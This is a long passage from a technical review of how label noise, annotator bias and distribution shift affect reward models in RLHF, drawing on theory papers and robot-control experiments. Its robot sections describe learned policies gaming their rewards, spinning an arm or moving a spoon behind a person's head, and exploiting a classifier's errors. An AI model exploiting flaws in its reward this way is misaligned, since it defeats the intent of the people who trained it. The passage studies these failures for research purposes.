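The variance for sources is 1/100 of the variance for completeness, so the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons to learn the value of a source as precisely. Without flips, that means a million comparisons instead of 10,000. The increases from noise and shift multiply, so a flip rate of 0.25 raises the number to four million.

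Label noise barely affects how well the reward model ranks answers by completeness, but it nearly doubles the chance that the model prefers answers without sources, from 16% to 31%. The score on a held-out test of cooking and study questions would barely change, because sources matter in only 1% of the test's pairs. Quadrupling the noisy dataset to 40,000 comparisons would bring the chance back down to 16%, again with almost no change in the held-out score. A plateau in in-distribution accuracy is therefore weak evidence that more data of the same kind would not help on new prompts.

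If no training pair differs in sources, the weight on sources has no effect on the training loss, and a weight of 5 gives the same predictions on the training data as a weight of −5. Its final value depends on where training started and on any penalty that the developer adds to the loss. In the formula, Σ has no variance in that direction and vᵀΣ⁻¹v is infinite, so increasing n does not help. Collecting pairs that differ in sources would help, because that changes Σ.

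The training comparisons need to cover the features that matter on the new prompts, but not necessarily the same topics. If the language model represents an unsupported claim in the same way in a recipe and in tax advice, comparisons of recipes can teach the reward model to penalise both. This may be how reward models generalise to some unfamiliar subjects. It also fits the small loss that Hong and colleagues measured on unseen prompts, where the feature differences were probably similar to those in training.

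The same principle holds beyond weighted sums. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) considers models that can represent the true relationship exactly. It proves that ordinary maximum likelihood, which for reward models means minimising the logistic loss, gives an error on the new distribution of about

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T measure how much information a typical example from the training and new distributions, respectively, provides about the parameters. The expression averages vᵀΣ⁻¹v/n over the new comparisons. Under these conditions, no method that uses only the training data can do better by more than a constant factor, even if it gives extra weight to the training pairs most like the new prompts.

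### Choosing the highest score

A reward model with low average error can still lead a developer to choose bad responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with n comparisons, the error in a reward model's d weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n) when measured by its effect on the kinds of comparison in the training data. They also construct a case in which picking the highest-scoring response still fails, however many comparisons the developer collects.

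Their example has four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, which differ only in the feature with weight 0.1. The remaining comparison, between B and C, is the only evidence about the feature with weight −1. Although C is better, B wins this comparison with probability σ(−1), about 27%. If B wins, the fitted weight on that feature is positive, and A and B both outscore D, the best response. The developer then loses at least 1.0 in true reward.

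Collecting more comparisons of A and B never lowers the 27% chance of failure. In the coverage formula, the poorly covered feature has variance 1/n, so vᵀΣ⁻¹v equals n and cancels the n in the denominator. This failure can happen without mislabeling, because even careful annotators sometimes choose the worse response under the Bradley-Terry model. A flip rate of 0.25 would raise the chance to 38%.

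Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called pessimism, which scores each response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data:

pessimistic score = θ̂ · (φ − φ₀) − c√((φ − φ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − φ₀))

Here θ̂ is the list of fitted weights, φ₀ is the feature vector of a baseline response, and c shrinks roughly as √(d/n). A baseline is necessary because comparisons measure only differences in reward. With C as the baseline, the penalties on A and B never shrink, because the data contain little information about how either compares with C. The penalty on D does shrink, even though no annotator saw D, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B. The method therefore ends up selecting D as n grows.

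The choice of baseline can undo this. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example belongs to B. With B as the baseline, C and D would get the large penalties and the method would choose A, losing 1.0 in true reward.

Pessimism also doesn't supply the missing information. It guarantees a policy nearly as good as any alternative that the data cover well, so it can miss an excellent response of an unfamiliar kind, and it doesn't help rank two unfamiliar responses. It may also be impossible to apply directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving a policy far from its starting point serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the policy's responses close to those that annotators compared. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes between collecting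 more relevant comparisons, which improves the reward model's fit to the training distribution, and collecting comparisons closer to what the policy writes, which reduces the mismatch between the training distribution and the policy's responses.

### Guarantees for short training runs

These results describe a model that has fully minimised its training loss, but developers usually stop training a language model earlier. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) analyses a limited number of training steps. It studies preference optimisation methods such as DPO, so its findings apply to implicit reward models, and only by analogy to explicit ones.

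In their setup, each prompt is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and there are two possible one-word responses. The prompts form two groups, each with a different correct response. Concentration (γ) measures how tightly each group clusters around its average direction, and separation is the angle between the two average directions. The authors flip each label with probability ε and ask how often the trained model prefers the wrong response on new prompts from the same two groups.

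They prove that, with high probability, this error rate stays below a small limit as long as

ε ≤ ½ − O(((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N))

where N is the number of training examples and O(·) hides a factor that depends on the separation. The limit itself does not depend on ε, so flips do little harm up to a threshold, and the threshold approaches one half as N grows. For weakly concentrated data, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which contains the same noise factor as before.

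The guarantee relies on the first steps of training, which move the model along the difference between the averages of the two labelled groups. Random flips multiply the length of this difference by 1 − 2ε, but with enough examples they barely change its direction. Im and Li limit the number of steps so that the boundary between the two predictions stays close to this initial direction, before the model can fit individual wrong labels.

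The proof is better evidence for this mechanism than for any particular dataset size. Its conditions require the average directions to be more than 156 degrees apart and can all hold only with more than 26 billion examples. Im and Li also ran simulations far outside those conditions, with 200 to 2,000 examples in 512 dimensions, and found the same pattern. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates when there were more examples or the groups were more concentrated.

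They found a similar effect of separation when they fine-tuned Llama models on statements written to reveal particular attitudes. Accuracy began to fall at lower flip rates for statements about a "desire to remove safety precautions" than for a topic whose two groups were better separated. Separation also depended on the model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama separated the groups least and tolerated noise worst, while an 8-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions did best on both. These tests did not vary the number of examples. They also do not measure generalisation under shift, because the test statements came from the same datasets as the training statements.

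### Conditions for the optimistic result

More noisy comparisons help on new prompts only if the noise is random. The flip rate can vary from pair to pair, and as long as it stays below one half, the majority label for each pair won't be reversed. But if annotators reward length, the labels consistently favor longer responses, and more data only lets the reward model estimate that preference more precisely.

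The reward model must also be flexible enough to reproduce the preference probabilities in the labels. Random flips can break this condition because they shrink the reward differences implied by the labels, and the shrunken differences no longer add up across pairs. Suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 6, 5, 2.5 and 0, and annotators compare only W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. With unlimited labels and a flip rate of 0.25, the reward model scores W 1.09 above Z, X 0.91 above Y, and Y 0.91 above Z. It therefore scores X 1.81 above Z, which wrongly places X above W even though all three compared pairs are in the right order. If annotators had compared all the pairs equally often, the fitted scores would have kept the right order, so the risk is greatest when a dataset links many responses only indirectly.

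Coverage is harder to guarantee for a neural network than for a weighted sum, because training changes the features as well as the weights. When Zhu and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear rewards, their upper bound on the error includes a term that does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. They leave open whether a better proof could remove it.

Finally, the reward model must not memorise the wrong labels. With one label per pair, mistakes average out only if the model has to treat similar pairs alike. A large network can instead fit each pair separately and, on a mislabeled pair, learn a score difference in the wrong direction well beyond the ln 3 that averaging would allow. Pan and colleagues warn that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to memorise erroneous patterns. More comparisons make it harder for a network of a given size to memorise them all, but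 repeated passes over the same data make it easier.

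## How can more noisy comparisons increase error on new prompts?

Adding comparisons can increase a reward model's error on new prompts if the new labels share a bias, if the model memorises individual wrong labels, or if the dataset grows to a size that the model can only just fit. Depending on the case, error either rises as the dataset grows or only stops falling.

### Annotators who reward length

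Suppose that the true reward of a response is its quality, but some annotators judge by quality plus length. Quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1, and a share f of the data comes from the biased annotators. A linear model fitted to the annotators' reward differences averages the two groups, so it scores responses by

quality + f × length

For near-ties, fitting the logistic loss to comparisons gives about the same weights. The model ranks a pair wrongly when the response with the higher score has the lower quality. If quality and length are normally distributed, this happens with probability

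arccos(c) / π, where c = (1 + fρ) / √(1 + 2fρ + f²)

Here ρ is the correlation between quality and length, and c is the correlation between quality and the model's score.

Suppose the training prompts ask for explanations, and better explanations tend to be longer, so ρ is 0.8. On some new prompts, length has nothing to do with quality. Others ask for a one-line answer, and the better answers tend to be shorter, so ρ is −0.5.

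| Biased share of data | Error on training prompts (ρ = 0.8) | Error on new prompts (ρ = 0) | Error on new prompts (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

The reward model's preference for length does little harm on the training prompts, because the longer response is usually better there. On requests for one-line answers, the same model can misrank a third of the pairs. If every annotator favors longer responses, a held-out test won't reveal the problem, because its labels have the same bias.

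Adding more data from the same mixture of annotators doesn't change the figures in the table. When f is 0.5, error on one-line answers settles at 16.7%.

Error rises when the added comparisons are more biased than the old ones. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons from careful annotators and adds 10,000 from biased ones. This raises f from 0 to 0.5 and error on one-line answers from near zero to 16.7%. If the developer had started with only a few hundred careful comparisons and the reward model had many features to learn, random error could have been larger than the bias, and the biased comparisons might have helped at first.

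Error can also rise while the mixture stays the same, depending on how the developer penalises large weights. If f = 0.5 and there is a strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, the model gives length no weight, because quality alone predicts the labels well, and it makes no errors on one-line answers. As the dataset grows, a fixed penalty has less effect, the model starts to give length some weight, and error rises to 16.7%. With a penalty on the squared weights, error falls instead, because this penalty spreads weight across correlated features. When it is very strong, length gets 93% as much weight as quality, and error on one-line answers falls from 31% to 16.7% as the data grow.

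### Random mistakes that the model memorises

Random mistakes can also do harm if the reward model memorises them. Suppose a careless annotator prefers a bad recipe to a good one. The quality of the recipes doesn't explain this label, so a model that fits it has to use something else about the pair, such as the mention of a particular ingredient. This is a nuisance feature, one that doesn't affect the true reward but may correlate with it in the training data.

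Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, prove that relying on many nuisance features can be costly under a distribution shift. They study a linear classifier, which we can treat as a reward model by giving it the differences between two responses' features. The classifier uses K nuisance features, with weights whose sizes lie between τ and M. The shift leaves the relevant features alone and changes each nuisance feature by an independent random amount with spread σ. On average, weighted by the size of the weights, the features move by at least γ in the direction that counts against the correct answer. If the classifier's largest score for a positively classified example is C, and C is less than τγK, the shift reverses its answer on such an example with probability at least

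1 − exp(−K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²))

For example, suppose a reward model uses 100 nuisance features with weights of 0.1 and gives the better response a lead of 1, which is also its largest lead. New prompts move each feature by an average of 0.2 against the better response, with a spread of 0.5. These changes reduce the lead by 2 on average, so the theorem guarantees that the model ranks the pair wrongly at least 86% of the time. If the changes were normally distributed with the same spread but averaged zero, they would mostly cancel and reverse the ranking only about 2% of the time. Memorisation can therefore cause few ranking errors in-distribution, where the nuisance features vary independently, but many more on prompts that shift them together against the better response.

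The theorem assumes that the classifier has these weights. To show that label noise can produce them, Sanyal and colleagues analyse a linear model that fits every noisy label exactly with the smallest possible weights. They prove that at least one nuisance weight will be large, but the theorem requires every nuisance weight the classifier uses to meet a minimum size.

They varied the amount of data in a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the training labels flipped. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on new examples from the same distribution and fell on shifted examples. Accuracy rose on both when no labels were flipped. Larger datasets with flipped labels also led the model to use more nuisance features. A fixed penalty on the weights could partly explain this, since chance correlations with the flipped labels are more likely to outweigh the penalty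 when the loss is summed over more examples. But models trained on larger datasets did worse on the shifted examples at every penalty strength the researchers tried.

This is direct evidence that more noisy data can increase error, but Sanyal and colleagues designed the shift separately for each trained model. They moved each nuisance feature by 0.25, about 0.8 standard deviations, against the sign of its weight. When they varied the angle between the shift and the most damaging direction, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy below 45 degrees, but the relationship became positive as the angle approached 90. They argue that a shift at exactly 90 degrees is unlikely and that a slight deviation from it is enough to cause harm. However, a direction chosen at random among 299 features would usually be within 7 degrees of 90, where their simulation shows little harm.

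Comparisons make the condition harder to meet, because a linear reward model's score difference doesn't change if new prompts add the same amount of a nuisance feature to both responses. To increase error, the shift has to make the features that the model learned to reward more common in the worse response.

The rise in error must also eventually stop in this simulation. Because the number of features is fixed, the random flips average out as comparisons are added, and the nuisance weights approach zero. If a neural network is large enough to keep memorising wrong labels as the dataset grows, its error can keep rising. At a flip rate of 0.25, there are 2,500 wrong labels in 10,000 comparisons and 25,000 in 100,000.

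In one of their tests on images, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour partly predicted the label, but less well in the test set than in training. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on this test set when few of the training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. The description of the experiment suggests that the researchers assigned the colours after flipping the labels. If so, colour would predict wrong labels as well as right ones, making the noise partly systematic.

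In the other test, about 400 networks classified satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the type of object matched a particular region, and the researchers corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those that did better in-distribution again tended to do worse out-of-distribution. The relationship was positive, though weaker than without noise, among networks that early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller size kept from fitting all the labels. The relationship was close to zero when the labels were noisy but had no link with region. These image tests compare different networks, so they don't show whether a given network would get worse with more data.

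### A peak in error as the dataset grows

More data can hurt even without a shift or a bias. In sample-wise double descent, test error falls as the dataset grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains this with a linear model that predicts a number from d independent features. The true weights have a combined length of 1, and the recorded values contain random noise with standard deviation σ. With n examples, the model's expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is approximately

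(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) when n is less than d

σ²d/(n − d) when n is greater than d

The term 1 − n/d is the error from what the model has not learned, and it shrinks with more data. The terms with σ² are the error from fitting noise. When n is well below d, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest norm. When n equals d, only one set fits, and it generally needs very large weights to match the noise. When n exceeds d, the model can no longer fit every example, so the noise starts to average out.

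The table gives the error for 1,000 features. The last column gives the error when training includes a penalty on the squared weights, with its strength tuned to the noise.

| Examples | σ = 0.1, no penalty | σ = 0.3, no penalty | σ = 0.1, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 700 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 8.92 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
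| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. With σ = 0.1, error starts to rise at about 900 examples. With σ = 0.3, it starts to rise at about 700 and reaches a much higher level. More data eventually reduces error in both cases, so a developer who compared 900 examples with 990 would conclude that more data hurts, while one who compared 900 with 2,000 would conclude that it helps.

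The formulas apply to new examples from the training distribution. The large weights near the peak should also cause errors on new prompts, especially when the responses differ in ways that were rare in training, but Nakkiran does not test this.

Larger models can show the same pattern. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) identifies cases in which even quadrupling the training data makes a neural network worse. OpenAI's blog post on this work, *Deep double descent*, gives an example from language translation and reports that the peak in test error is most prominent when the researchers add label noise.

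The usual reply is that the peak comes from too little regularisation, which is any restriction on how closely a model fits its training data. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with the tuned penalty in the table, expected error never rises as the dataset grows. The best penalty strength in this setting is dσ² divided by the squared length of the true weights, but a stronger fixed penalty also removes the peak. Tuning also removed the peak in the paper's experiment classifying images of clothing with 500 random features.

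The proof assumes that noise is the same for every example, which is unlikely for preference labels. The paper includes a counterexample with two features, where 98% of examples involve a noiseless feature and 2% involve a very noisy one. Even with the best penalty, error rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two, because a single penalty strength has to suit both features. The increase is only about 0.3%, so the counterexample disproves the general claim but doesn't suggest a large practical risk.

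Distribution shift is a more serious limitation because developers usually tune a penalty on held-out data that resemble the training data, and the strength that works best there may not work best on new prompts. In the length example, a weak penalty works best on the training labels, while one-line answers need a penalty on absolute weights that is strong enough to remove length.

### Reward models that learn features of the dataset

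Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for dataset artefacts, patterns that come from how the data was collected. They trained reward models on two sets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment that they used has 137,000 pairs, with every response from the same model.

For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They left some users' data out of each copy's training set, so that each pair was used to train 20 copies but not the other five. They then compared the probabilities that the two groups gave to the recorded choice. A large gap means that the model could predict the choice only after training on it. They used a separate model to find which features of a pair predicted this gap.

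In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models never received the language models' names, so they must have relied on style or other differences in the text. On unseen pairs, they were much less accurate when the preferred response came from a usually weaker language model.

Reward models have some reason to rely on a writer's style, because some language models do write better responses. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as users did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. But relying on style leads to errors when the link between style and quality changes, as it could when a developer scores responses from a new model. The gap also tended to be large when users had stated a strong preference, so the reward models weren't memorising only doubtful labels, though the study doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

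In Community Alignment, the reward models were much less accurate on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these users joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the models had memorised a trait linked to the recruitment wave. These users may instead have had different preferences, which the models could not learn from other people's comparisons.

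As the earlier example would predict, the reward models did well on unseen pairs in which the user had chosen the longer or more complex response. They relied more on having trained on a pair when the user had chosen the shorter response. In PRISM, the chosen responses in the pairs with the largest gaps were often brief, sometimes just one word. Responses that complied with the user's request had a similar advantage over refusals.

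The results are correlational, so they do not establish what caused the reward models' choices. Verhoeven and colleagues also did not measure whether larger datasets make these problems worse on new prompts, because they did not vary dataset size and they took their held-out pairs from the same datasets.

### Large pretrained models and a single pass over the data

Of these problems, a shared bias is the most likely when a developer fine-tunes a large pretrained language model for one epoch, or one pass over the comparisons, because the model can learn the bias without memorising anything. The same preference for length appears across thousands of different pairs, so a single pass is enough to learn it. Pretraining may make this easier if the model already represents length or style clearly. But one pass over more data with the same bias should bring error to a plateau. Error would keep rising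 only if the biased share grew or the model picked up the bias gradually.

Memorising random mistakes is less likely to matter. During a single pass, training computes the loss on each pair before the model learns from it, so memorising a label cannot reduce the loss on it. Sanyal and colleagues' satellite experiment also suggests that the most severe harm occurs only when networks fit all their noisy labels.

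Verhoeven and colleagues provide rare evidence on the number of passes for reward models themselves. Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one epoch and lower after three:

| Dataset | Accuracy after one epoch | Accuracy after three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 65% | 63% |
| Community Alignment | 72% | 69% |

They deliberately analysed memorisation in the three-epoch models, so the artefacts they describe may be weaker after one epoch. They also trained only 2% of the model's parameters, which earlier research suggests reduces memorisation. A version with 3 billion parameters memorised slightly more but gave similar results overall.

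Models can memorise training pairs even in one epoch. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, which means the models had retained something about individual pairs after seeing them once. Some datasets also repeat responses within a pass. When a PRISM user rates four responses to a prompt, the ratings yield up to six pairs, and each response appears in up to three of them. If the user misjudges one response, the same mistake may appear three times in one epoch.

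A double-descent peak is the least likely of these problems in this setting. It occurs when a model can only just fit its training data, and training for a single pass normally ends well before that point. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes extra data as harmful to medium-sized models trained for a fixed, large number of epochs, and notes that early stopping makes double descent less pronounced. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers should not expect double descent with ordinary regularisation, and point out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

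The risk is greater if the developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear layer on its hidden states, without a regularization penalty and until the loss stops falling. With 4,096 features, such a layer can usually fit up to about 8,000 comparisons even if the labels are random, and more if they follow a pattern. Reward model datasets of that size are common enough for the peak in error to matter. Small networks trained for many epochs, including some used in robot control, can have the same problem.

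## What did the robot-control experiments with larger noisy datasets find?

In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward networks for simulated robots. They reported that, when some labels were wrong, adding comparisons made the resulting policies worse. A revised version appeared at ICLR in 2023. Unlike the language-model studies described so far, this study varies both the number of comparisons and the noise, but the evidence that noise caused the harm is weaker than this summary suggests.

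### Tasks, trajectories and labels

In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known reward function that serves as the gold reward. In Reacher, for example, the robot loses points at every time step for its distance from the target and for the force it uses.

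In these experiments, responses are replaced by trajectories, which are records of what the robot did in one attempt. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then produced trajectories of varying quality by replacing some of its actions with random ones. A simulated user compared pairs of trajectories by return, the sum of the rewards over all time steps.

The three datasets contained 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The code that Tien and colleagues released builds them from 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, pairing each trajectory with every other one. The largest dataset therefore has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only 8 times as many trajectories.

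The standard reward network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Training ran for up to 100 passes over the comparisons and stopped early if the loss on held-out comparisons had not fallen for 10 passes. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps and scored it with the true reward. They also measured the reward network's pairwise accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

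### More data without label errors

In the first experiments, the simulated user always chose the trajectory with the higher return. The figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |
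| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 5.7% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 43.7% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% |

Policies trained directly on the true reward succeeded in 83% of attempts at Reacher, 99% at Feeding and 97% at Itch Scratching. The tasks were therefore learnable, and the learned rewards caused the failures even though they ranked most test pairs correctly.

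In Reacher, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The learned reward gave a slight bonus for joint speed, a nuisance feature in this task. The bonus did little harm on the test pairs, where the reward network correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the new policy could spin the arm much faster than any arm in the training data, so even with a small weight on speed, the bonus outweighed everything else in the learned reward. With the largest dataset, the spinning policy earned 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3.4.

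In Feeding, the network had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two rise and fall together while the spoon is in front of the face, as it is in successful attempts. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the policy moved the spoon behind the person's head.

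More data raised test accuracy in all three tasks, but true return improved steadily only in Feeding. In Reacher, true return fell sharply with the largest dataset although the success rate rose from 5.3% to 10.0%, so whether the policy got worse depends on the measure.

### More data with label errors

Tien and colleagues then compared dataset sizes using a simulated user who makes mistakes. This "stochastic" user chooses between two trajectories with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. The errors are therefore random, occur mostly when the two trajectories are nearly tied, and follow the same model that the training loss is based on.

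The experiment used noisy datasets of 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons to train reward models. The task was apparently Reacher, the only one for which the paper lists other measurements at both sizes with noisy labels. A graph in the paper shows that the larger dataset led to policies with a lower true return, even though its reward models had higher held-out accuracy (99.5% versus 98.5%).

An early version of the paper attributed the drop to a rising share of wrong labels, arguing that as a dataset grows without becoming more diverse, its trajectories become more alike and the user confuses them more often. However, the published version reports that 2.73% of labels were wrong in the medium dataset and 2.87% in the large one, too small a difference to explain much of the drop. Similar error rates are to be expected if both datasets sample trajectories in the same way, because near-ties are then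 equally likely in each.

The large dataset has more wrong labels than the medium one, about 1,500 compared with about 195, but it also has more correct ones. If errors at this rate were spread evenly over the pairs, only about 13% more comparisons would be needed to make up for them, and the large dataset has more than seven times as many comparisons as the medium one. If averaging were the only factor, the large dataset should therefore have produced a better reward model. Something else must explain the drop, such as memorising errors through nuisance features or a difference in training unrelated to noise.

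### How far the learned rewards were from the true one

To look at the learned rewards without relying on a trained policy, Tien and colleagues used the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC removes differences between two reward functions that cannot affect which policy is best, then measures how closely the functions correlate over a chosen set of states and actions. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

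distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. These are the distances from the true reward in Feeding:

| Labels | On training states | On states reached during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| With errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training states but further from it on the states that mattered for the policy. Testing on data like the training data would therefore have made the wrong reward look better.

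Label errors may explain the better fit on training states. A user who never errs gives the same label whether two returns differ by 0.1 or by 10, so the labels show only which return is higher. A Bradley-Terry user errs more often when the difference is small, so the error rate also indicates the size of the difference. EPIC measures correlation, which depends on these sizes as well as the order.

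These differences are small, however, since all four distances correspond to correlations between about 0.95 and 0.97. The choice of states matters more than the noise. In another table, what appears to be the same error-free reward has a distance of 0.309 on states from policy training, probably because those states came from a different policy.

The reversal between training states and policy states also appeared when Tien and colleagues enlarged the reward network, so it isn't specific to noise. The learned reward's distance from the true reward fell from 0.233 to 0.210 on training states but rose from 0.598 to 0.707 on states from policy training, which means it had essentially no correlation with the true reward on those states.

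They also estimated how far each policy had moved from the training data by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the data. They used the classifier's outputs to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. The sum of the two divergences is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

| Experiment | Shift, labels without errors | Shift, labels with errors |
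|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | 6.76 | 8.86 |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | 7.37 | 6.74 |
| Feeding, with nuisance features | 4.73 | 13.19 |
| Feeding, without nuisance features | 6.99 | 8.05 |

The Feeding results fit the idea that label noise does harm through nuisance features. Label errors nearly tripled the shift when the network's inputs included those features, but raised it by only 15% when they did not. Policy performance followed the same pattern, falling sharply when noise and nuisance features were both present.

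The Reacher results are harder to reconcile with the explanation that a larger noisy dataset hurts performance by driving the policy further from the training data. That should have increased the shift, but with noisy labels the shift fell as the dataset grew, and at the larger size it was lower than with error-free labels. A policy can still perform worse after a smaller move in a worse direction, but these measurements don't support the proposed mechanism in the task where extra noisy data apparently reduced performance.

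### Separating the effect of noise from the effect of size

In Reacher, the same increase in data also lowered true return when no labels were wrong, from −11.9 to −42.7. Some or all of the drop with noisy labels could therefore have occurred without the noise. To blame the noise, we would need to know that adding data hurt more with noisy labels than with clean ones.

The two Reacher experiments may not be comparable. The noise experiment's accuracies of 98.5% and 99.5% are higher than any in the error-free results, so it probably used different input features or a different network. The graph shows that policies did worse with noisy labels than with error-free ones at a given dataset size, but it doesn't establish that noise turned helpful data into harmful data.

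Chance could also explain the result, because one unusual policy can dominate an average of three runs. For example, two Reacher runs with returns near −12 and a third near −104 would produce the −42.7 in the table. The third run could plausibly be a policy that learned to spin the arm at full speed.

The researchers also tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights only on the medium dataset, because tuning required a lot of computation. They then used the same settings for the large dataset. In earlier examples with linear models, the best penalty can change with the amount of data, so retuning might have reduced or removed the drop.

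The conclusion of the paper's early version is more cautious than its discussion of the noise experiment. It states that noisy preferences make poor generalisation worse and that collecting more of them from the same distribution does not fix the problem. The evidence supports that claim fairly well for Reacher, but gives much weaker support to the stronger claim that the extra noisy comparisons themselves caused the harm.

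### Adding comparisons from the new policy

Tien and colleagues tested whether collecting more data in rounds would fix a lack of fast-spinning arms in the training data. In each round, they sampled 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, and added the results to the dataset. They then trained the existing reward network and policy a little further. After 50 rounds they had sampled 500 new trajectories, more than the 324 used for their largest fixed dataset. The policies still performed poorly, even though test error was very low.

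This result is surprising if coverage is the whole problem, since comparisons involving the new behaviour should teach the network to penalise it. One possible reason is that early mistakes persisted because the researchers kept training the same network and policy each time. The policy could also have started exploiting a new flaw in the reward after each correction.

The researchers also tried to keep the policy near the training data by penalizing states that a classifier labeled unfamiliar. None of the four penalty strengths helped. The classifier was fixed during policy training, and they suspect that the policy learned to exploit its errors as well.

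Later work on control tasks addresses related problems. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a small benchmark for spurious correlations in preference data. They propose choosing new comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty and by transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C). Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods for detecting noise mostly assumed uniform errors. They define errors that depend on the trajectories' features, their similarity or the margin between them. Both studies address the kinds of flaws in preference data rather than whether a larger noisy dataset is worse than a smaller one.

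### Differences from language reward models

The distribution shift in the Reacher experiments came from optimising a policy against the learned reward, so it was a shift in responses. The target's position in Reacher is analogous to a prompt, but the experiments were not designed to test unfamiliar targets. The results therefore don't show whether noisy comparisons help a reward model judge answers on new subjects.

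The distribution shift was also more extreme than in typical RLHF. The robot policies learned from scratch and could adopt any behaviour the learned reward favoured. A language model starts RLHF already able to write sensible responses, and developers usually penalise it for moving far from that starting point.

The reward networks were not pretrained and were trained on the same trajectories many times. In the largest dataset, each trajectory appears in up to 323 comparisons per pass, for up to 100 passes. This gives a network far more opportunity to learn the peculiarities of individual examples than a language reward model has in one pass over mostly different responses. However, a pretrained model brings its own nuisance features, such as length and style.

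The noise levels also differ. Fewer than 3% of the robot labels were wrong, whereas agreement between human annotators often implies flip rates of 16% or more. Scaling the robot result up to those rates would be a mistake, because the experiment does not establish how much of the drop came from the wrong labels.

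## What happens to language reward models when noise is added to their labels?

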